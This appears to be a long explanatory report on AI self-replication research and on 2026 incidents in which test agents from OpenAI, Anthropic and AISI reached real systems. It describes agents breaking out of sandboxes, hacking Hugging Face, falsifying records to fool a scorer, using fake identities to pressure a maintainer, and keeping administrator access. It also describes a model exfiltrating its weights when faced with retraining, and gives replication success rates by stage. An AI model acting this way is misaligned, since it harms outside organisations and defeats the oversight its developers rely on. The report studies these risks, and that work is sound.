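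The first task had already appeared in a report from the same laboratory, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) added the second in version 1.5 of that report. Their results match those of Zhang and colleagues almost line for line, so the two publications describe one experiment. The exception is Qwen3-32B, whose results with and without step-by-step reasoning are swapped. Zhang and colleagues had concluded that reasoning makes agents more restrained, but whether the second task supports that conclusion depends on which version is correct. Liu and colleagues tested newer models such as GPT-5.2 for other risks, but their replication results cover only models from mid-2025 or earlier.

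Liu and colleagues also describe how individual trials went wrong. One agent kept adding instances where the automatic process would soon remove them. Another had already set up a stable replacement, but when it saw the original service still shrinking, it concluded that its fix had failed and created another replacement. These agents had trouble recognising that they had finished, which is a different problem from wanting to survive.

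The clearest case of a model trying to copy itself for its own reasons comes from a 2024 experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues. They trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. As Air and colleagues recount, the model then tried to copy out its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in the control condition. This fits Bostrom's idea that an agent has a reason to protect its goals from change. However, the case is artificial, because the behaviour took special training and a specific threat to produce, and the model is now several generations old.

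The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has evidence on the other side from testing leading models since November 2023, which it summarised in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, states that no model in these tests showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour. Air and colleagues report that this finding covers self-replication, even though the models had become much better at the skills it requires. The finding predates the July 2026 incident.

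Good behaviour in a test is also becoming harder to interpret. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open-weight reasoning models in more than 1,000 invented situations that gave them a chance to deceive, cheat or undermine controls. It detected such behaviour in 14 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Newer models had much lower rates than older ones, but the paper suggests that some of them may increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated.

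Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies and concluded that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible". The label describes the strength and direction of the evidence, and they stress that it is not a probability. They gave self-preservation the same grade, based on a few narrow experiments. They rated autonomous replication lower, as "speculative", because the two studies they found pointed in opposite directions.

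None of the 19 studies gave strong evidence that its results would hold outside the laboratory. Uuk and colleagues think researchers may never be able to get such evidence responsibly for the most dangerous behaviours. They also suspect that their sample contains too many striking results, since these attract the most attention. It seems that models sometimes copy themselves when it helps with a task, but that nobody has yet shown a model spreading for its own sake without special training or a threat. Their review does not cover deliberate release by people.

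### Release by people

Air and colleagues argue that both criminals and groups aligned with governments have reasons to release an AI agent that spreads by itself. They mention offensive cyber operations, sanctions evasion, intelligence gathering and keeping access to systems already breached. People with little money may soon be able to release one too, because all the models that completed the replication test are available to the public, and the hardware for the smaller ones rents for one or two dollars an hour.

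A model's training can still lead it to refuse to spread. In Air and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.4 refused to take part in 46 of 82 runs, and one of the open-weight Qwen models refused in 77 of 124. But the refusals were erratic, with the same Qwen model refusing in none of 114 runs at the second machine in the chain and in 327 of 421 at the third. A determined person can also remove an open-weight model's safety training altogether.

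Deliberate release makes the first of the six claims much more likely to be true, because it takes only one person. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10,000 people could release such an agent and that each had a one in 10,000 chance of doing so in a given year. If they decided independently, the chance that at least one would do it that year would be about 63 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to AI systems themselves. A tendency that appears in one session in a million will appear often if people run millions of sessions a day.

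An open-weight model also has no developer to escape from, and a small one needs far less hardware. But such a system would be weaker, and probably worse at breaking into well-defended machines and staying hidden.

The possibility of human release adds much less support to the later claims. A thief seeking money or a spy seeking information has no obvious use for a system that takes power over everyone, including them. Most people who released such an agent would have good reason to keep it small, quiet and under their control. They might not be able to, since the copies would be running on other people's machines.

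## Can today's AI systems copy themselves onto other computers?

Some AI systems can copy themselves onto computers that researchers have prepared for them. In 2025, AI agents set up working copies of themselves on computers they could already log in to. In 2026, agents broke into the target computer and then installed a copy, and some of those copies did the same to another machine. Published success rates range from zero to more than 80 per cent, but they are hard to compare because each group of researchers defined replication differently.

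To spread, an agent has to gain access to a suitable machine and install itself there, and each copy must be able to do the same. Most of the experiments left out at least one of these steps or made it very easy.

### Copying with access already granted

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University in Shanghai tested every step of copying an AI system to another computer except breaking in. They defined self-replication as an AI system creating, without human help, a separate running copy of itself with the same functions, on a device it already has access to. The agent had to log in to the target, transfer the files, install any missing software, and start both the model and the harness. A trial succeeded if both then ran on the target and responded to requests. The copy also had to be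 able to keep running if the original stopped.

That last condition is why Pan and colleagues mainly tested open-weight models. A copy of an agent based on OpenAI's o1 would still have depended on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could have stopped it by switching the model off.

Of the 32 systems in the test, 11 succeeded. The smallest of these used a model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), small enough to run on a personal computer. Success rates rose with size, from 10 per cent at 14 billion parameters to 70 per cent at 123 billion. But each system had only ten trials, so a score of 70 per cent is compatible with a true rate from about 40 to 90 per cent. Size alone did not determine success, since Air and colleagues cite a 70 per cent success rate from the same study for a model with 32 billion parameters.

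These results seemed to contradict earlier tests by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which found that their own models could complete few of the important tasks involved in replication. Both companies, like Anthropic, treated self-replication as one of the gravest risks at the time, though Anthropic and OpenAI have since dropped it as a trigger for safeguards. The models that succeeded at Fudan ranked well below o1 on public scoreboards, so greater ability probably doesn't explain the difference. Pan and colleagues suspect that the harness explains it, and complain that the companies published too little about theirs for anyone to repeat the tests. The task itself is probably also part of the explanation, because once an agent has access to a machine, most of the remaining work is routine system administration, such as copying files, installing software and checking that a program responds.

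Pan and colleagues also tried three harder situations, and report successful cases in each. In one, the target lacked software, disk space and full network access. In another, the researchers told the agent to avoid being shut down. In the third, nobody mentioned copying. While working on an unrelated task, the agent found signs that people intended to shut it down, and copied itself to keep pursuing its long-term goal. Only the third case is evidence about propensity, and the researchers had built that situation to see whether the agent would copy itself.

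### Twenty skills, tested one at a time

A month later, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute published a test that took the process apart. Black, Stickland and colleagues, in *RepliBench*, wrote 86 tasks in 20 families, covering four areas: obtaining resources, getting model weights out, setting up copies on compute, and keeping those copies running for a long time. (The institute's web page for the study gives the number of families as 201. This is a misprint, since 86 tasks cannot fill 201 families.)

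RepliBench tested five leading models on 20 families of tasks and concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication, although the models could do many of the tasks involved and were improving quickly. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine when given the hardest versions of the tasks.

The scoring was generous, because a model got ten attempts and needed to succeed only once. If the attempts are independent, a model with a 7 per cent chance of success on each one has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.5). Outside the test, an agent can usually repeat a failed software installation, but a company that catches it giving a false identity may not let it try again.

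The models could rent machines from cloud providers, write programs that spread by themselves, and copy out model weights protected by simple security. But they struggled to pass "know your customer" checks, which companies use to confirm a new customer's identity, and to set up copies that would keep working for long without attention. Identity checks only hinder an agent that rents machines, because one that breaks into them doesn't have to pass a check. The difficulty of keeping copies running applies however the agent gets its machines.

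According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, cited by Air and colleagues, measured capability in self-replication rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. Scores like these do not show that a model could complete the whole process. Air and colleagues point out that *RepliBench* scored each skill separately and never required a model to carry out all the steps in order. An agent can be good at every step and still fail because it loses track between them.

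### Breaking in first

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the American research group Palisade Research combined the steps and added breaking into the target machine. In each run, an agent started on one machine and had to take over a second, which was running a web application with a single deliberate security flaw. The agent had to find the flaw without being told what it was, use it to gain control of the machine, copy a model and harness across, and get the model to answer a request. In most runs, both "machines" were containers, closed-off environments that share one physical server but behave like separate computers.

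The researchers carried out more than 1,000 runs with ten models and recorded how far each run got along a sequence of eight milestones. The results for four of the models show where the failures were:

| Runs reaching each milestone | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Runs in which the model did not refuse* | *36* | *37* | *36* | *47* |
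| Found the application | 36 | 37 | 35 | 45 |
| Obtained login details | 36 | 37 | 35 | 34 |
| Logged in | 36 | 37 | 35 | 31 |
| Gained full control | 36 | 37 | 35 | 30 |
| Found the model's files | 35 | 37 | 35 | 12 |
| Copied the weights | 8 | 32 | 35 | 9 |
| Started the model | 4 | 26 | 34 | 9 |
| Model answered a request | 2 | 6 | 29 | 9 |

The success rate of Anthropic's Claude models rose in nine months from 6 per cent with Opus 4 to 81 per cent with Opus 4.6. Opus 4 already took control of the target every time, but it usually failed to transfer the weights. Opus 4.5 transferred them in most runs and started the model in 26, but got an answer from it in only six. The improvement therefore came from getting better at installing a large AI model on an unfamiliar machine and making it work, not from better hacking. Companies want their coding agents to have this installation skill, so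 ordinary progress in AI is likely to improve it further.

The success rate of OpenAI's models rose later and by less. GPT-5 failed in all 47 of its runs, and GPT-5.1 failed in all 85. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, succeeded in 12 of 36 runs (33 per cent).

The Claude and GPT models could not access their own weights, so Air and colleagues gave them the weights of Qwen3.5-122B to install instead. The figures of 81 and 33 per cent are therefore the rates at which these models broke into a vulnerable machine and set up a different, less capable AI system there. To copy itself, Claude Opus 4.6 would first have had to get its weights out of Anthropic's systems, which nobody tested. Air and colleagues ran these trials mainly to estimate how well open-weight models might do once they became as capable as the Claude and GPT models.

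All the percentages also exclude refusals, which made up 517 of the 1,153 runs that Air and colleagues list. Counting refusals as failures hardly changes the success rate for Opus 4.6, which succeeded in 29 of 40 runs overall, but lowers the rate for GPT-5.4 from 33 to 15 per cent. Excluding refusals makes sense when measuring capability, but not when estimating how often a model with its safety training intact would copy itself if asked.

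Only the open-weight models replicated themselves in the full sense, by copying their own weights. Of the four tested, all made by the Chinese company Alibaba, three succeeded at least once. Qwen3.5-122B did so in 19 per cent of runs. The researchers had split the work between two agents because the whole job produced more text than one could keep track of. The model failed most often at the halfway point, where the first agent had taken over the machine but did not manage to launch the second. Qwen3.6-27B, a newer and much smaller model, succeeded in 33 per cent of runs using a single specialised chip.

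Air and colleagues write that this small model "matches" GPT-5.4, but the two figures are less comparable than that suggests. GPT-5.4 did the whole job as one agent, used a different harness, and had to install a model several times the size. Two Qwen models with the same number of parameters, one generation apart, make a fairer comparison. The older one succeeded in none of its 25 runs, and the newer one succeeded in 4 of 31.

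Pan and colleagues demonstrated autonomous AI self-replication on machines their agents could log in to, a year before the study by Air and colleagues. Air and colleagues claim to be the first to combine copying with a break-in, and to show that a copy can make another. Euronews (2026) nevertheless reported their study as the first known demonstration of autonomous AI self-replication.

### From one copy to the next

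Air and colleagues tested chains of copies in two ways. In the first, they saved the state of a machine on which Qwen3.5-122B had installed itself, then started new runs from there against a second target with a different flaw. They repeated this with a third target. The success rate fell from 19 per cent at the first machine to 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third.

The milestones suggest that the copies did not get worse. They gained full control of their targets in 94 and 96 per cent of runs, compared with 64 per cent for the original, but were less successful afterwards at moving the weights and getting the model to run. A copied file of weights is identical to the original, so any difference in performance must come from the targets or from how the previous agent had set up its machine. With only ten successes at the second machine and six at the third, the success rates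 at those two machines could easily be the same.

At these rates, an agent with one attempt at each machine would have about a one in 1,000 chance of completing an unbroken chain of three. But an agent that fails may be able to try again. At 9 per cent per attempt, ten independent attempts give a 61 per cent chance of at least one success. On a real network, repeated failures would also give the machine's owner more chances to notice.

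The second test ran without containers or saved states, on four machines that Air and colleagues rented in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They put a web application with a different flaw on each machine outside Canada. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one set of instructions on the Canadian machine and then left it alone. The agent took over the American machine, copied itself and its instructions there, and started the copy, which did the same to the machine in Finland. The copy in Finland then did the same to the machine in India. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The last copy was working and could have continued, but the researchers ended the experiment.

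This is the clearest demonstration so far that an AI system can spread from machine to machine without help, even when the machines are far apart. But it was a single run, so it provides little evidence of how reliably a system could do this. If every step had the 33 per cent success rate that this model had against the first target, a chain of three copies would succeed only about once in 27 attempts.

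### How much easier than a real network?

Air and colleagues acknowledge most of the objections to their experiment. Each target had one easily exploited flaw and none of the defences a company would normally add, such as software that detects intruders or blocks suspicious requests. Login details for the machine were stored where a successful attacker would find them, which is rare in practice. A real intruder would usually need further steps to get from the web application to the machine running it.

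The instructions also named the target, so the agent never had to search the internet for a vulnerable machine with the right chips. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main obstacle to self-replication outside the laboratory.

They offer three replies. First, the types of flaw they planted turn up regularly in real software, even if real examples are better protected. Second, they were studying what happens after a break-in, and other researchers are already documenting how quickly AI systems are improving at breaking in. Third, they made little effort to get high scores, using general-purpose harnesses and training no model for the task, so a determined attacker could probably do better.

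The first two replies are reasonable up to a point, but the combined figure of 81 per cent has little meaning for real networks. If Opus 4.6 could break into only one real server in a hundred, its overall success rate would be no higher than 1 per cent, however good it was at the other steps. The figure is more useful as evidence about installation alone. Once Opus 4.6 controlled a machine with suitable chips, it installed a working model on it in 29 of 35 runs.

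Security specialists mostly accepted the result but doubted that it would carry over beyond the test environments. Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive cybersecurity, compared many of those environments to "soft jelly" in comments to the *Guardian*, quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. O'Reilly thought the research was valuable but expected a much less frightening outcome in a company network with even moderate monitoring. The experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* saw the model's size as the biggest practical problem. An agent has to move a model that may take up hundreds of gigabytes, far more than an ordinary worm, and that much traffic would probably look suspicious on a monitored network.

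Both objections depend on somebody watching the network. They are strong for a large company with a security team but weaker for a rented server that its owner rarely checks. The objection about size also weakens as smaller models improve, and the model that copied itself across three continents was one of the smaller ones in the test.

Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director and a co-author of the study, drew a much more alarming conclusion. Futurism quotes him warning that the world is fast approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. The experiment supports only part of his warning, since the agent did not have to find hardware or avoid anyone trying to remove it.

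### A worm built for the purpose

A month after the Palisade study, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) published *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, which reports results from a more varied network. They built a worm that runs an open-weight model on the machines it takes over and uses the model to work out how to attack the next ones. Their test network included Linux and Windows computers and internet-connected devices, with security weaknesses of kinds common in real company networks. The worm had to identify which weaknesses each machine had.

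Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, gives the worm's success rates by stage in his newsletter, *Import AI 467*. The worm identified a weakness in about 80 per cent of cases, exploited it in about 53 per cent, and copied itself in 88 per cent. Multiplying the three rates gives Clark's estimate of about 37 per cent for a complete attack.

Guan and colleagues' 88 per cent is nearly twice the rate for Qwen3.5-122B in Air and colleagues' experiment, but the harness accounts for some of the difference. Guan and colleagues designed theirs for spreading, with ready-made functions for the copying stage. Air and colleagues' agents had to work out how to move and start the model, which is where most of their runs failed. The 88 per cent therefore shows how well copying works when a person has done much of the engineering beforehand. This is relevant to deliberate release, where a skilled author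 would presumably do the same, but it is a poor guide to what an AI system could do without that preparation.

The worm also shows why a success rate per attempt can be misleading. Guan and colleagues found that when one copy failed to break into a machine, other copies tried different approaches until one succeeded. A worm with many copies can therefore get into machines that a single agent would usually fail to break into. Unlike in 1988, nobody was repairing flaws or removing copies while the worm spread.

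### Copies on cheap devices

In October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman concluded in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small AI models may be months away from being able to replicate on household devices such as television boxes and smart ovens.

Anthropic based its claim that small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices on several separate experiments. In one, a model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. In another, researchers ran a larger model, very slowly, across 15 cheap television boxes. The experiment closest to replication used eight cloud machines set up to behave like Android devices. Starting from one of them, an agent had to find the others, copy files across and get a model working on each. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon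 copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. It was the only open-weight model in the test to complete every step.

Smaller models could do many of the steps one at a time but made mistakes when they had to combine them. This is direct evidence of the gap that *RepliBench* could not measure. Zhou and Freeman expect the gap to close soon. By their own rough estimate, a small model will match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate. They also found that when small models left notes for later copies, success at setting up a model rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones.

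The study drew criticism within a day. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that it showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. According to Nolan, Kurtzer objected that the researchers' own software had launched the agents, that the agents had instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no login.

The objection about instructions is weak, because a test of capability has to tell the system what to do. The objection about the missing login is much stronger, because the agents did not have to break in, which makes the experiment closer to Pan and colleagues' test than to Air and colleagues'. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge this and, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), describe their result as an upper bound on real-world success.

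Kurtzer also has a point about replication. The Dispute Index notes that the model directing the copying ran on a separate server throughout, because the imitation devices were too small to run it. Switching off that server would have stopped the spread. This was not self-replication by Pan and colleagues' definition, because the copies could not have continued without the original. The finding that small models are improving quickly still stands, but no small model has yet completed the whole cycle on devices of this kind. Even one that matched GLM-5.2 would have shown only that it could spread to machines anyone could access.

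### What a harder test would need

The newest Claude and GPT models in Air and colleagues' experiment, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, date from February and March 2026, and both developers have released stronger models since. Researchers who repeated the test with the stronger models would learn little about how well those models could spread on real networks. Opus 4.6 already took control of the target in 35 of 36 runs and copied the weights in all 35, so a better model could score only slightly higher.

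A more informative test would use well-defended machines, leave the target unnamed, place the few machines with suitable chips among many without them, and have people trying to stop the agent. Such a test is expensive, and it becomes more dangerous as it becomes more realistic, because researchers would have to be sure they could contain a system they were asking to spread. Some evidence about real defences has instead come from accidents, including the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, whose targets nobody had prepared for a test.

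## What happened when AI agents got out of test environments in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandboxes, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Within two weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in their own tests had also acted against real organisations. None of the three reported that a model had copied its own weights.

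The agents were taking tests of hacking skill. In a typical test, the agent must break into a machine the testers set up and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Developers use these tests to find out how much harm a model could do, so they switch off some of the safeguards used in the versions they sell.

### Warning signs at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents were supposed to work in separate sandboxes without contact, but many shared an internal service from which they could download software. The incident began on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note on that service asking others to upload a file it could not reach. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, other agents found such notes the next day and began leaving their own. By 26 May, agents had found a way to reach the internet through the same service.

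An internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. But OpenAI acknowledged in a shorter account that the leaders who handled the security response in July did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered.

On 26 June, agents taking a test called ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the shared service. After a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, staff traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the service to exchange messages and reach other machines. The people on call nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the run. It continued for another week, until the agents' traffic overloaded the service late on 4 July. Responders then discovered that agents had taken over the service. They rebuilt it, which erased the messages. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

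### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July, agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board. The most detailed account of what followed is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

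The agents soon began to divide up the work. One of them sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and recipients often passed parts of their work to others. Agents adopted rules for pausing or vetoing a job, and they started signing messages after one agent accidentally impersonated another. But the coordination often broke down. One agent announced a risky step and invited vetoes, but waited only about 40 seconds before going ahead.

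On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. The next day, agents used previously unknown flaws to obtain confidential data from Hugging Face's servers and then run their own commands there. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join. About 700 took part in all, including more than 90 per cent of those active on the board at the height of the attack.

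In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one server process to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They eventually ran code in 41 server processes. They also downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of other private data.

The attack slowed early on 12 July, when many agents, including its main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended their runs, but could not identify it. On 13 July, Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

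Hugging Face had found the intrusion itself, with monitoring software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but the company did not yet know whose model it was. Staff had reconstructed events from a log of more than 17,000 actions. They found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets. Many developers download these files, so a malicious change could have affected machines far beyond the company.

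OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's agents were still active. Around midday (UTC) on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity inside OpenAI. Agents then gained administrator control of a research cluster before staff began stopping the tests, about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, ten days after its agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

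### What the agents were after

OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public account that the models had gone to extreme lengths to find a solution to the test and had taken solutions from Hugging Face's database. Press reports repeated this, including Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, which described an attack to steal the answers to a benchmark.

Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing the task. But the agents had read the research paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Some falsified parts of their own records to fool the scorer. The agents also wanted to learn how it worked so that they could fool it, and they hoped that Hugging Face held data from other runs of the test that would help.

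The investigators had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. The main motive was learning about the scorer for roughly 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30. The two motives overlap considerably, and the investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully. In its own August account, OpenAI still described looking up solutions as a primary driver. The first accounts had the emphasis wrong, but they were right that the agents were trying to cheat on a test.

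The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

Impossible tasks helped cause this. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. Agents that worked longer on a task were more likely to end up on the board.

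Training probably contributed as well. OpenAI found that during a training run for the research model, agents had increasingly probed the systems around them and had sometimes earned rewards by doing so. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted this finding because OpenAI may have inadvertently taught its models some of the behaviour behind the attack.

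Many agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. OpenAI does quote some agents that declined to take part, and one agent vetoed another's proposal to email the owner of a private dataset, on the grounds that it would manipulate a real person. No agent alerted a human. Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so.

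As in other incidents, the agents overstepped their limits because their tasks were blocked. In this case, their motive outlasted any single task because agents with different tasks shared a project and passed the project on. The agent that started the main board was running out of computing budget when a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent gave its notes to the new one, which then directed hundreds of others.

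### How reliable is the investigation?

Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI, over three visits. They had some 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they relied on AI agents to read them and checked a small number of passages themselves. The agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but they could not rule it out. They also could not question the research model, which had driven most of the attack.

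OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues, and it allowed only 30 word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say they noted every removal that mattered to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They also disclose that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

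The number of agents and messages is more certain than the agents' motives. The investigators traced a random sample of messages to the agents that had sent them. Many transcripts had gaps, but the investigators estimated that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. The evidence for the motives comes mainly from AI summaries of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI is the only detailed source for the events of May, the break-in to its own systems after 13 July and the role of training, because the investigators' remit did not cover them.

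### Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes six runs, the earliest from April, in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its announcement had not noticed the break-ins.

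These models did not have to escape. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake by Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had left the connection open. The models reached real systems while looking for invented ones, and three different models reacted differently when signs appeared that the targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had the same name as its fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
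- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Early on, the model reasoned that this would be wrong if the internet were real, then talked itself into believing that it was still in a simulation.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the target was real and stopped.

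Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this doesn't reliably show how often Claude would attack a real system, because Anthropic does not say how many of the runs actually had internet access. The search also missed a case in January, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to outside systems. Anthropic discovered this only in August. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Unlike OpenAI's agents, the models in all four incidents worked alone, for 10 to 34 hours, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*.

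### The UK government's tests

AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) confirms that agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those runs used Mythos 5 and one used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is about one in five of the 43 Mythos 5 runs and one in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents took 19 such actions in total, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol, but most were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so they are not 19 independent pieces of evidence.

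In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press a volunteer maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Another agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing accounts it had set up, which later agents found and used. The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped every run within about an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases human vigilance was almost the only thing that prevented it.

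AISI is unsure how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. In some runs, faulty instructions led an agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly, so faulty instructions are only part of the explanation.

On 4 August, the day AISI published its report, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testers, AISI and Irregular, had seen its models go beyond the limits of a test. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* dates the Irregular incident to 29 July, two days after Anthropic had told Irregular about its own cases. A configuration mistake had again left the internet open, and OpenAI's models attacked a real website that they mistook for part of the test. Irregular ran the environment in both companies' incidents,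 so these cases are weaker evidence of a general pattern than cases from unconnected testers would be.

### Did any model copy itself or try to stay running?

The table sets the incidents against the six claims that the takeover scenario requires.

| Claim | OpenAI's July incident | Anthropic's four cases | AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to spread | No recorded attempt to copy a model | No, according to Anthropic | None reported |
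| Gets out | Yes, through previously unknown flaws | Internet left open by mistake | Internet open on purpose |
| Runs copies elsewhere | None recorded | None recorded | None recorded |
| Stays unnoticed | About two days at Hugging Face | Up to seven months | About three days |
| Grows | Drew in agents that OpenAI had started | No | Later agents reused accounts |
| Gains power over people | No | No | Tried to deceive a few people and failed |

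OpenAI's technical report describes in detail what the agents took and does not mention model weights among it, but it never states outright that no weights were copied. Anthropic states explicitly that Claude did not exfiltrate itself or deliberately try to escape in any of the first three incidents.

OpenAI's agents ran programs on Hugging Face's servers, but those programs only carried out instructions from models that were still running at OpenAI, which could switch them off. This was not self-replication under the definition that Pan and colleagues used in their replication tests, which requires a copy to keep working when the original stops. The agents didn't multiply either. The number of agents on the message board grew from about 50 to 1,200 in a few days because more of the agents that OpenAI had launched found it.

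The agents tried to keep the access they had gained. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator rights. Access can therefore outlast the agent that obtained it, even if no agent plans to survive. This makes cleanup harder, because stopping every agent does not remove what they left behind.

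There is little sign that the agents valued their own survival. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to crash their runs or make them fail their tasks, because the results would help other agents. One hesitated because it still had a very large computing budget left, but agreed after others urged it to. The volunteers often had less to lose than it seems, since many thought the scorer would fail them anyway.

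This behaviour is evidence against a drive in each agent to keep its own run going. It is weaker evidence against the instrumental reasoning Bostrom described, which allows an agent to accept deletion as long as something with the same goals carries on. Most of these agents ran the same model and were working on the same project, so the project could survive the loss of any one of them. It is not known whether they would have tried to protect the project from people. OpenAI did not ask the investigators to examine whether the agents would have done something worse under other circumstances.

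### A warning shot or a badly configured test?

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", by which it means evidence that capable agents can now get around technical controls, work together without permission and do dangerous things no one told them to do. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the incident showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen from a language model in a hacking operation. Platformer complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications.

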